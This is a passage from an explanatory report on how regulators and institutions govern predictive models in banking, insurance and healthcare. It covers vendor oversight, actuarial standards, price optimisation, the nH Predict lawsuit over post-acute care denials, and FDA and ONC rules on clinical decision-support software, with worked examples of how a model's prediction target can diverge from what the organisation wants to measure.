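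SR 26-2 recognises that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still advises banks to understand the model's design and development data, and to check that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. A bank that customises the product should document and justify its adjustments. These usually concern the cut-off or the weights, and a bank can document them thoroughly without learning what the model predicts. SR 11-7 was more direct, expecting even small banks without their own developers to choose models and variables that suited their business and to make sure that each model was appropriate for its intended use.

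A vendor can define its model's target in one sentence without revealing how the model works, so a bank should be suspicious if the vendor refuses. The bank can also test the score without seeing the code. It takes loans that have run their full term, obtains the score each borrower had on the day of application, and checks who repaid, much as in the table of four-year and seven-year loans. A small bank may have too few defaults to learn much from this, but it could pool results with the vendor's other customers.

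Supervisors are also loosening their approach to third-party risk. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a 2026 proposal to replace the 2023 guidance on vendors and other outside firms. Banks could match their checks to the risk of each relationship and accept some remaining risk where there are few alternatives. Under the proposal, a bank might reasonably keep a vendor's model with an imperfect target, provided it knows what the target is. The proposed text would be non-binding, like SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced the extension three days before the original November 16 deadline. Greenberg Traurig points out that many vendors now build on another company's AI, so the bank may depend on a firm with which it has no contract. Under the OCC's framework, the bank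 generally remains accountable for what it outsources.

### Who signs in Britain and Canada

SR 26-2 advises banks to define who is responsible for each activity, but it doesn't require a particular person to sign the statement of purpose. Britain comes closer to requiring this. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under SS1/23, every model should have a clear statement of purpose, design objectives and a design that suits its intended use. The board approves the framework for managing model risk, and the bank names a senior manager to take overall responsibility for it. British regulators can fine or ban senior managers personally.

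However, the senior manager answers for the framework, while the business and control functions remain responsible for individual models. If the invented bank were British, its chief risk officer might have to explain why no procedure had caught the two-year target, even if she had not seen it herself. The model's owner would have accepted the target, and that owner would probably be the head of consumer lending, whose bonus benefits from it.

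Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, so it would apply to the life insurer with the five-year target if that insurer operated in Canada. Institutions must give a rationale for each model, including its purpose and intended use, and assign the roles of owner, developer, reviewer and approver. The institution itself appoints the people who sign, and E-23 has no counterpart to Britain's senior manager.

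Supervisors in all three countries want a written purpose, but none explicitly requires a bank to compare the target (what the model predicts) with the construct (what the bank wants to measure). A firm could attach its written record of how it chose the target, so that the approver approves the gap between the two as well as the model itself.

### Denial notices and the Earnest settlement

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give reasons to applicants they refuse. A lender generally has 30 days to send a notice, which must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

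With a points-based score, one accepted way to find the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among other applicants. Suppose a woman gets 10 points for the length of her credit history, where the average is 35, and 30 points for income, where the average is 38. The lender lists her short history first and her income second. If the history is wrong, she can have it corrected.

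The points depend on the target. A model that predicts arrears within two years may give a lot of weight to a long credit history, while one that predicts repayment over seven years might give more weight to income. The same woman could then receive the same two reasons in the opposite order. Both notices would be accurate, but neither would tell her what the lender had tried to predict. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't even require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the OCC's new framework doesn't fill this gap. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that examiners may consider whether a bank can trace an AI output to a rationale good enough for such a notice, but this too concerns the reasons rather than the target.

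Public authorities can examine a model more closely than an applicant can. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over the design of its lending models and rules. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and to notices that gave inaccurate reasons for refusals.

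The college default rate was an input, and it may well have improved the model's predictions. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on discretionary decisions by its own staff, which bears more directly on what the models were built to predict. A model trained this way predicts whom employees would approve, as in the example of the life insurer whose model copies its underwriters. The state did not argue that default is the wrong thing for a lender to predict, and no court ruled on any of the allegations because Earnest settled. Earnest agreed to test its models for discriminatory effects and to put written controls in place. The attorney general relied on consumer protection and fair lending law, which applies to lenders regardless of what bank supervisors write about model risk.

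## Insurers: actuaries, regulators and lawsuits

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to insurance companies, which the states regulate. But insurers employ actuaries to estimate what future claims will cost and to set or check many prices, and the actuarial profession has its own rules about models.

### What an actuary should know about a model's purpose

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* has covered American actuaries' work on models since October 2020. It defines a model's intended purpose as "the goal or question, whether generalized or specific, addressed by the model". An actuary who designs a model should confirm that it can serve this purpose, and an actuary who selects or reviews a model should confirm that it reasonably serves it. An actuary who uses a model should make reasonable efforts to check that its structure, data and testing fit the purpose. The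 actuary's report should disclose the purpose and any material limitations.

Suppose an actuary at the invented life insurer prices twenty-year policies for applicants whom the system accepts automatically. Her mortality table predicts 50 deaths among 10,000 such customers in the first five years and 450 in the next fifteen. The standard suggests, among other tests, comparing a model's output with past results over a given period. Over five years, she finds about 50 deaths, as predicted, but over twenty she finds 590 instead of 500, because the model accepted people with slowly progressing diseases. At $500,000 per policy, the 90 extra deaths cost the insurer $45 million. Because she is pricing twenty-year policies, the standard gives her good grounds to insist on the longer comparison and to object to the five-year target.

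The actuary would have weaker grounds if the head of underwriting had only asked her to confirm that the model predicts deaths within five years. The definition of intended purpose ends with the words "within the context of the assignment", and the sponsor often gives the assignment. An actuary could do the narrower job perfectly without considering deaths after the fifth year.

The standard applies when relying on the model would materially affect its intended user, meaning anyone the actuary identifies as able to rely on the output. This is usually the insurer, not the applicant. A model that underprices policies clearly matters to the insurer. But if a model trained on past underwriting decisions overcharges people with well-controlled diabetes, those customers bear most of the harm, so the standard gives the actuary less reason to look for this error.

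### When data scientists build the model

The standard binds only actuaries, and only within their own responsibilities. The profession can investigate and discipline an actuary who ignores it. Data scientists have no comparable disciplinary body. If an insurer's data scientists build a model for its underwriters and no actuary is responsible for any part of it, the insurer has nobody with a professional duty to understand what the model is for.

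The board began work on modelling in the late 1990s, mainly because actuaries were pricing property insurance with earthquake and hurricane models that other specialists had built. Under the current standard, an actuary who relies on someone else's model and can't fully examine it should disclose how much she relies on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to learn how it works in general, its main strengths and limitations, and what its developers intended it to do.

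At the life insurer, the pricing actuary could meet this last expectation by asking the data scientists what the model is for. If they reply "to predict mortality", she still needs to ask which deaths they counted and over what period to know the target.

The standard is weaker than the bank guidance on independent review. An actuary "may consider" a review by another professional, and should consider keeping documents that would let another qualified actuary assess the work. An insurer could make up most of the difference by requiring an actuary's written opinion on every model that affects price or cover, whoever built it. In that opinion, the actuary should answer a question that the sponsor can't narrow, such as whether the model's target fits the policy the insurer is selling.

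### Price optimisation, a question that regulators ruled out

Regulators have sometimes objected to the question a model was built to answer. In the early 2010s, some American car and home insurers used software to predict how likely each customer was to leave if the price went up, and used the prediction to help set prices. The industry called this price optimisation.

Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer $760 a year in expected claims and expenses. One compares prices every year, and the other never does.

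| Price | Profit if the driver stays | Chance the shopper stays | Expected profit from the shopper | Chance the loyal driver stays | Expected profit from the loyal driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $40 | 95% | $38 | 95% | $38 |
| $880 | $120 | 30% | $36 | 90% | $108 |

The insurer earns the most by charging the shopper $800 and the loyal driver $880. Its model may predict perfectly who will stay, and there is no target gap, because that is exactly what the insurer wants to know. Neither an accuracy test nor an underwriter's review of only one of the two files would reveal a problem.

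Maryland's insurance commissioner objected in 2014, and regulators in about twenty jurisdictions eventually did the same. State laws generally forbid prices that are "unfairly discriminatory", which regulators take to mean that two people with the same expected costs should pay the same. In a 2015 white paper, a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners recommended that states bar insurers from adjusting a person's price based on how sensitive she is to price or how likely she is to shop around or complain.

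Insurers replied that they had always departed from purely cost-based prices, for instance by holding down an increase to keep customers, and that the software only made this judgement more systematic. They had a point about the history, but the software also predicted which customers would fail to notice an increase, which a manager doesn't need to know to limit increases for everyone.

The regulators could rule out this question because the law already specified what a price should reflect. They also had access to the pricing plans that car and home insurers file with the states. Telling an insurer which question to ask instead is much harder. No statute specifies whether a hospital programme should select patients by illness, by expected benefit or by cost.

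Enforcement is also difficult because an insurer can predict loyalty without calling it that. Since 2022, British rules have instead barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. A regulator can check this by comparing two prices, without knowing what any model predicts.

### Who answers for a model under the NAIC bulletin

The NAIC adopted its bulletin on AI in December 2023, but the bulletin is a template that has no force until a state issues it. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, roughly half the states have done so. The bulletin expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees. It also expects insurers to investigate their vendors and seek contracts that let them audit the product. The insurer remains responsible for decisions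 it makes with someone else's model.

A board can oversee such a programme without learning what any particular model predicts. If the invented health insurer's directors see only a policy document and a count of models in use, they have no reason to ask about the cost target. A one-page list would give them a reason to ask if it showed, for each high-risk model, the decision it informs, what it is meant to measure (the construct) and what it actually predicts (the target).

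The bulletin also advises insurers to match their controls to the possible harm and to the extent of human involvement in the final decision. An insurer that took this as a reason to test a model less when a person reviews each case could miss a wrong target, because the reviewer is poorly placed to notice it.

Colorado has gone further than a bulletin by adopting a governance regulation. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation covers external data about consumers, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, and the models that use them. Insurers must keep an inventory that describes each of these models, its purpose and its outputs. They must also set up a governance group with members from areas such as underwriting, actuarial work, data science and customer service.

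Such a group could be a good place to find a wrong target, because an underwriter who knows about slow kidney disease would be in the same room as the developer who chose a five-year target. That depends on whether the group discusses the target or just approves an inventory. The group may also never review a model that uses only an insurer's own records.

In Europe, EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including many used in claims handling and car insurance. EIOPA treats human oversight as a job for the board and the compliance, audit and actuarial functions, as well as for the staff who work with a system. Oversight therefore goes beyond reviewing individual cases and involves people with the standing to challenge a system's purpose. The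 opinion's examples of useful records include the insurer's reasons for using AI. Recording the model's target next to those reasons would make the two easy to compare.

### What state examiners ask

State regulators can already examine an insurer's books and conduct. To help them ask about AI, the NAIC drafted four optional questionnaires, Exhibits A to D of its *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*. The right-hand column below gives an estimate of how well each could reveal that a model has the wrong target.

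| Exhibit | Subject | Would it expose a wrong target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much the insurer uses AI | No, but the examiner learns where to look |
| B | How the insurer governs AI | No, but it may identify who should have questioned the target |
| C | Details of high-risk models | Yes, if the insurer has to name the recorded outcome that the model predicts |
| D | The data that models use | Possibly, if the answer covers outcomes as well as inputs |

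Twelve states, including Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin, began trying out the tool in March 2026, according to the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). According to August minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions, and the states met nearly every week to compare experiences. The August update described how the states were using the tool but did not cover what they had found about insurers' models.

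PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators want to understand a system's purpose, its training data and how the insurer validated it. Asking about purpose gets closer to the problem definition than asking only about accuracy. But an insurer can answer "to identify members who need extra support" without mentioning that the model predicts cost, so the examiner also needs to ask what outcome the developers trained the model to predict. An insurer that also operates in Canada will need a written rationale for each model under Guideline E-23 from May 2027, and an American examiner could ask for the same document.

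The pilot led to several new drafts and a new name, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains the changes in the draft that the working group planned to propose for adoption in mid-November. The group had received more than 20 comment letters from industry groups, vendors and consultants.

Some of the changes strengthen the tool. Examiners can ask whether a model's validators are independent of its builders, and which changes to a model lead to a new validation. Under the draft's guidance, regulators should also consider whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to judge how the model performs, and whether the insurer can show that the review works, for example with override rates. Override rates alone can't show that, and an examiner would learn more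 by asking a few reviewers what the score on their screen predicts.

Other changes weaken it. The working group removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", which industry groups had opposed. The phrase probably refers to inputs that stand in for characteristics such as race, not to models that predict the wrong target. Still, an insurer that ran such tests on the commercial health score might have noticed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

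Regulators may also exclude generalised linear models and some other predictive models from the exercise, on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already give the states enough oversight of them. That reasoning works for car insurance, where a regulator can see how the insurer sets its prices, but less well for the invented life insurer. American states mostly don't approve life insurance prices in advance, so if the insurer's five-year model were a generalised linear one, an examiner who excluded it might never see it. The exclusion is optional, so an examiner can avoid this by first checking whether a filing exists.

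The August minutes also record a talk by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength. When he asks insurers how they govern AI, the most consistent answer he gets is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation. He thinks an insurer should be able to give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. By that standard, the best evidence that a model predicts the right thing would be a case where someone questioned what it was predicting and the insurer changed the target.

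Imsirovic also described how an insurer can end up with a poor arrangement that nobody chose. A pilot works, more people start to use the tool, and the company realises only later that it never adapted the process around it. A problem definition can go wrong in the same way. If the health insurer first used its cost model to set reserves, cost was the right target, but it became the wrong one when somebody started using the score to assign nurses.

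### What nH Predict is supposed to estimate

Regulators can ask what a model is for but rarely publish the answers, though a lawsuit can make some of them public. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a model that predicts how long patients stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs, or the relatives they represent, had private Medicare plans from the company. The suit also names naviHealth, which has managed care after hospital stays for these plans since July 2019 and which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

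UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool". The tool estimates a patient's length of stay, how much function she may regain, how much therapy and help at home she may need, and how likely she is to return to hospital. It also reports where similar patients went after their stay. Its stated purpose is to help everyone plan for her discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for her home in time.

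Predicting length of stay makes sense for that purpose. A family that needs to install a ramp wants to know roughly when the patient will come home, and an error of a few days does little harm.

Whether Medicare should pay for another day is a separate question. Medicare covers a nursing facility stay if, among other requirements, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient. Someone has to judge this from the patient's condition at the time, because the average stay of similar patients doesn't show whether this patient meets those requirements.

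Suppose ten patients look identical to the model on the day they arrive, and each stays exactly as long as she needs to. Their stays are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 21 and 40 days. The average is 17, so a perfect model predicts 17 days for each of them. Seven patients leave before then. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, the decision affects only the other three, and it is wrong in each case because they all still need care.

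The prediction also gets out of date. If T is the length of stay and X is what the model knew on arrival, then

E[T | X] = 170 ÷ 10 = 17 days

E[T | X, T > 17] = (18 + 21 + 40) ÷ 3 = 26.3 days

Once a patient has stayed more than 17 days, the best estimate of her total stay rises from 17 days to about 26. That is an average, and it would be too long for two of the three patients. To know whether one of them still needs care, a reviewer has to look at how she is doing now.

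The length of a patient's stay doesn't exactly measure how much care the patient needed. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, which gives them a reason to keep some patients longer than necessary. Patients whose insurer stops paying may leave too early. An insurer can therefore reasonably question a long stay, but it still needs evidence about that patient, because past stays can't show which days were unnecessary.

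### What the patients allege and how UnitedHealth answers

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth treated nH Predict's estimates as decisions, did not let employees depart from them, and disciplined or dismissed those who did. It says the company stopped paying for Lokken's care after about 19 days and for other patients' care after as few as 8, although the patients' medical providers had found the care necessary. On this account, UnitedHealth used a forecast of how long similar patients stay to decide how long each patient needed to stay.

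UnitedHealth denies this. It says naviHealth's care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists who work with patients and facilities, can approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to a medical director. The company says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

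UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though the coordinators make the final choice of date. A patient with a predicted stay of 14 days may therefore face a review earlier than an equally ill patient with a predicted stay of 30. Even if a doctor who never sees the prediction judges both patients fairly, the prediction would still have affected which patient had to justify her stay first.

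The patients' lawyers also cite a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the arrival of nH Predict, but naviHealth took over the reviews at about the same time, with its own staff and procedures, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from the model.

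### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the case is now about whether the company kept that promise.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is about whether doctors made the denials, as the insurer promised, which is a much narrower question than whether length of stay was the right thing for nH Predict to predict. UnitedHealth could win by proving that doctors made every denial, even if the model was a poor guide to need, and it could lose if the model replaced the doctors, however accurate it was. The lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx concerns a similar promise that a medical director decides.

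The evidence may still cover how the problem was defined. UnitedHealth argued that documents about how its developers designed nH Predict were irrelevant to a contract claim. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely disagreed in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9. The table lists her main decisions.

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
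|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals and its expected benefits | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Documents on its design and approval, and the names of the people involved | Documents on whether it complied with accepted medical practice |
| The internal AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and the board's members | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
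| Documents on buying naviHealth to manage these claims, and the savings it projected | General figures on the value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of staff who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

Some of the documents go back to 2017, so the patients' lawyers can compare practices before and after nH Predict. The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce them.

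The documents that set out the development goals could be the most useful for finding out who chose the target. A goal such as "help families to plan for discharge" would support the company's account, while "reduce the average stay by two days" would suggest that the model had another purpose from the start. The approval papers could show whether anyone compared length of stay with Medicare's test, and the AI Review Board's papers could show whether the board considered that comparison or only looked at accuracy.

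Without the data and rules, the patients' experts will find it hard to test the model. They can learn from the design documents what it was meant to predict, but not how well that target tracked patients' need for care. The public may never see the documents the lawyers get under the order, because companies often require that such material stay confidential.

Records about incentives may help settle the claim that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. The dates of denials will be harder to interpret. If most denials came within a day or two of the predicted discharge, the patients would say that the model's prediction determined the denials. UnitedHealth could answer that coordinators naturally scheduled their reviews around that date and that doctors then decided independently.

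At the time of the order, the two sides were still gathering evidence. The patients were seeking to represent a nationwide class, but the court had not yet approved this. No court had decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care.

### What successful appeals can and can't prove

The most widely quoted number in the case is an alleged "90% error rate". In their original complaint, the patients said that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and they treated this as nH Predict's error rate. Even if the figure is accurate, it isn't the model's error rate, because it covers only denials that somebody appealed, and UnitedHealth says its doctors made those decisions. The 2026 motion contains a different allegation, that over 80% of prior authorization denials were reversed on appeal.

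The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those that the insurer or an outside judge reverses, and u the share of wrong decisions among the denials that nobody appealed. If every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of all denials that were wrong is

w = ar + (1 − a)u

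An appeals report includes a and r but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The table shows how much uncertainty this creates. The second row uses the 2023 figures for all private Medicare plans from an earlier section, rounded to 12% and 80%.

| | Appealed (a) | Reversed (r) | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
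| All private Medicare plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

With so few appeals, a reversal rate of 90% is compatible with almost any overall error rate, though the true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among denials that weren't appealed (u) is probably lower than the reversal rate (r). But some of the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

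Reversals are also hard to interpret because one patient can account for several denials. Frank Perry, whose estate is among the plaintiffs, allegedly had coverage cut off during four admissions. A denial reversed because of new records may also have been reasonable when the insurer made it.

High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate. If a medical director's decisions are usually reversed when reviewed, and the insurer ignores the pattern for years, it will find it hard to claim that it takes review seriously.

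The insurer can estimate u by reviewing a random sample. Suppose it selects 400 denials that nobody appealed and asks outside doctors to reassess them without seeing the original decision or nH Predict's estimate. If the doctors find that 60 were wrong, u is 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. With the figures in the second row, the overall share of wrong denials is then

w = 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 0.228

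or about 23%. That is far below 80%, but it would still mean that nearly one denial in four was wrong.

Even this figure is little help in judging the software's target, since denials can be wrong for many reasons. Appeals have the same limitation, because whoever hears one decides whether a single patient still needs to be in a nursing home and has no reason to ask what the software predicted or why.

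The insurer can use the same 400 files to help check the target by adding the predicted discharge date to each one after the doctors have finished. Suppose 30 of the 100 denials made within two days of that date were wrong, compared with 30 of the other 300. The error rate would be 30% near the predicted date and 10% at other times. Coordinators' scheduling could explain why many denials came near the date, but not so easily why those denials were wrong three times as often. The insurer would have good reason to suspect that its staff were using a planning estimate to decide who still needed care.

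## Healthcare: intended use and hospital approval

The patients' lawyers had to sue to find out how UnitedHealth's developers designed nH Predict. A hospital that buys a clinical tool can ask about its design before anyone uses it. By then, the maker has stated the tool's intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, may have tested the tool for that use. The hospital then decides whether to use the tool and what staff should do with its output.

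### What the FDA tests

American law treats software as a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. This definition, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, depends on purpose, not technology, so a maker's claims strongly influence whether the FDA examines its product. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labelling, marketing claims or functions can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

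Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new product must have the same intended use as the old one, so the maker has a good reason to copy an older product's intended use, and with it the question someone else chose years ago. Modise, Avanaki and colleagues (2025) add in *Introducing the Team Card* that this route often requires no clinical review.

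In 2018, the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that searches brain scans of possible stroke patients for a blocked large artery. If it detects a possible blockage, it sends a message to a specialist's phone while hospital staff read the scan as usual. For that use, the FDA needed to know how often the software agreed with expert radiologists and how much sooner the specialist was alerted.

Suppose a similar tool assesses 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a blocked artery. It flags 88 of those 100, and 90 of the other 900. Used as intended, it gets 88 patients with a blocked artery to a specialist sooner, and the 12 it misses wait their normal turn. Now suppose a busy hospital notices that 98.5% of the unflagged scans are clear and moves all the unflagged ones to the back of the queue. The 12 missed patients wait longer than they would have without the software. The tool is as accurate as before,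 but the hospital is using it to decide who can wait, a use the FDA never tested.

The FDA wrote to healthcare providers about this kind of misuse in April 2022. It reminded them that such software only helps to prioritise scans, and that a patient may have a blocked artery even if the software flags nothing. The FDA can act against a maker that promotes an untested use. But Congress did not give it authority over the practice of medicine, so it generally can't stop a doctor from using an authorised device for another purpose, and the hospital has to prevent that itself.

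The maker tests a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each patient. In the stroke example, the standard is expert radiologists' judgment of whether an artery is blocked, which is close to what doctors want to know. For a deterioration model, a maker might use transfer to intensive care as the standard, and the model could then pass the test by predicting transfers rather than deterioration.

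The FDA addressed this weakness in a guidance document it adopted in 2017 from an international group of regulators. A maker was supposed to show that its software's output had a valid association with the target clinical condition, that the software processed data correctly, and that using it achieved the intended purpose in the intended patients. The first requirement is close to a check on whether the target suits the construct. The FDA withdrew the document on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Its reviewers can still ask for such evidence, but the FDA no longer tells makers in a document to expect the request.

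### Decision-support software that escapes review

Many tools never reach an FDA reviewer. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
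4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for them, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the wording of the fourth criterion. In effect, the law lets a case reviewer take the place of the FDA. This is reasonable for software that recommends a drug and cites the trial behind it, since a doctor can read the trial. It works less well when the problem is what the software has been built to predict. Suppose software recommends extra support for a patient because she has been in hospital three times this year, and the doctor confirms the three stays. The doctor has reviewed the basis for the recommendation without learning whether future hospital stays are a good measure of who needs support.

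The same Act excludes administrative software, including the "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". That phrase fairly describes the commercial health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A developer could argue that such a score falls outside FDA review because it predicts cost, even if hospitals use it to choose which patients get a nurse.

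The hypothetical ward model would probably need review. A nurse has to act on its alerts within minutes, which leaves her little time to examine their basis, and JD Supra lists time-critical use among the factors that can trigger FDA oversight.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on January 6, explains how the FDA interprets the four criteria. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A single recommendation is often easier to use than a list. But the maker decides, at least at first, when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees no alternatives has less to prompt her to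 question the recommendation.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) considers the overall framework intact. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. They also point out that the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation, although the text doesn't specifically mention AI.

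The changes address a complaint about the 2022 version. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the statute. They may well be right, but as a result more tools can reach hospitals without an outside review of what they predict.

### The label that record systems had to carry

For a short time, hospitals could also get information about a predictive tool through their electronic record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that don't use a certified system, and 99% of hospitals had one in 2024. From January 2025, a certified system that supplied a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about it, called source attributes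 and nicknamed a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known limits, its training data and how the developer had validated it. The developer also had to describe the tool's output.

The label for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital might have given the intended use as "to identify patients who need support after discharge" and the output as "probability of an unplanned return within 30 days". Anyone who read both entries could see that the model doesn't predict need. But the developer could also have described the output as "a risk score from 0 to 100", which would have hidden the target. None of the attributes required the developer to explain why it had chosen that target or which others it had rejected.

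ONC has now abolished the label in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which appeared on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that from December 28 the rule removes the source attributes, users' right to see and edit them, and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. After public comment, ONC gave up many of its other plans and removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it kept its plan to abolish the label.

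ONC mainly argues that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. It also thinks that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the label wanted to keep it, and that some argued it was really for a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. They have the better argument, because a committee that reads a label once, before buying a tool, can protect every patient the tool would have assessed. Counting how often doctors click on the label at the bedside doesn't measure that benefit. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

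ONC points to FDA review and the nondiscrimination rule as safeguards, but neither is a good replacement. The FDA doesn't review the software that Congress excluded. The nondiscrimination rule forbids hospitals to discriminate through decision-support tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. But the commercial cost score did not use race as an input, so a search for tools that do would have missed it. Modise and colleagues report an objection, raised before the rule was final, that health professionals would have to audit algorithms without the expertise to do so and often without access to them.

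HTI-5 keeps a requirement that record systems collect users' feedback on evidence-based interventions, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline. It doesn't require this for predictive tools, whose targets are much harder to check against a guideline.

Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and require an update with every new version of a model. They should also ask for the target's exact definition and the reasons for choosing it. But they may have to pay for this information. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says commenters fear that vendors will sell removed features back to hospitals as premium extras. ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation rather than on lower prices.

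The label could return in some form. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

### A readmission model before a hospital committee

Because hospitals get less information from outside, more depends on their own approval processes. Stanford's data science team described one, the FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment, in NEJM Catalyst in 2024. It starts with what problem a tool is supposed to solve and why, and later covers how to install and monitor it. The team interviews the people affected to find conflicts between their values, estimates the tool's benefit with a simulation and projects its costs. The Health AI Partnership, a group of American health organisations, likewise makes "identify and prioritize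 a problem" the first of its eight decision points for adopting AI.

Suppose an invented hospital wants to use the readmission model, which its record vendor supplies. A typical committee would include a senior doctor, a nurse manager, a data scientist, and people from IT, legal affairs and patient safety. This hospital has also invited a pharmacist and a patient representative. Before anyone tests the model's accuracy, the committee asks:

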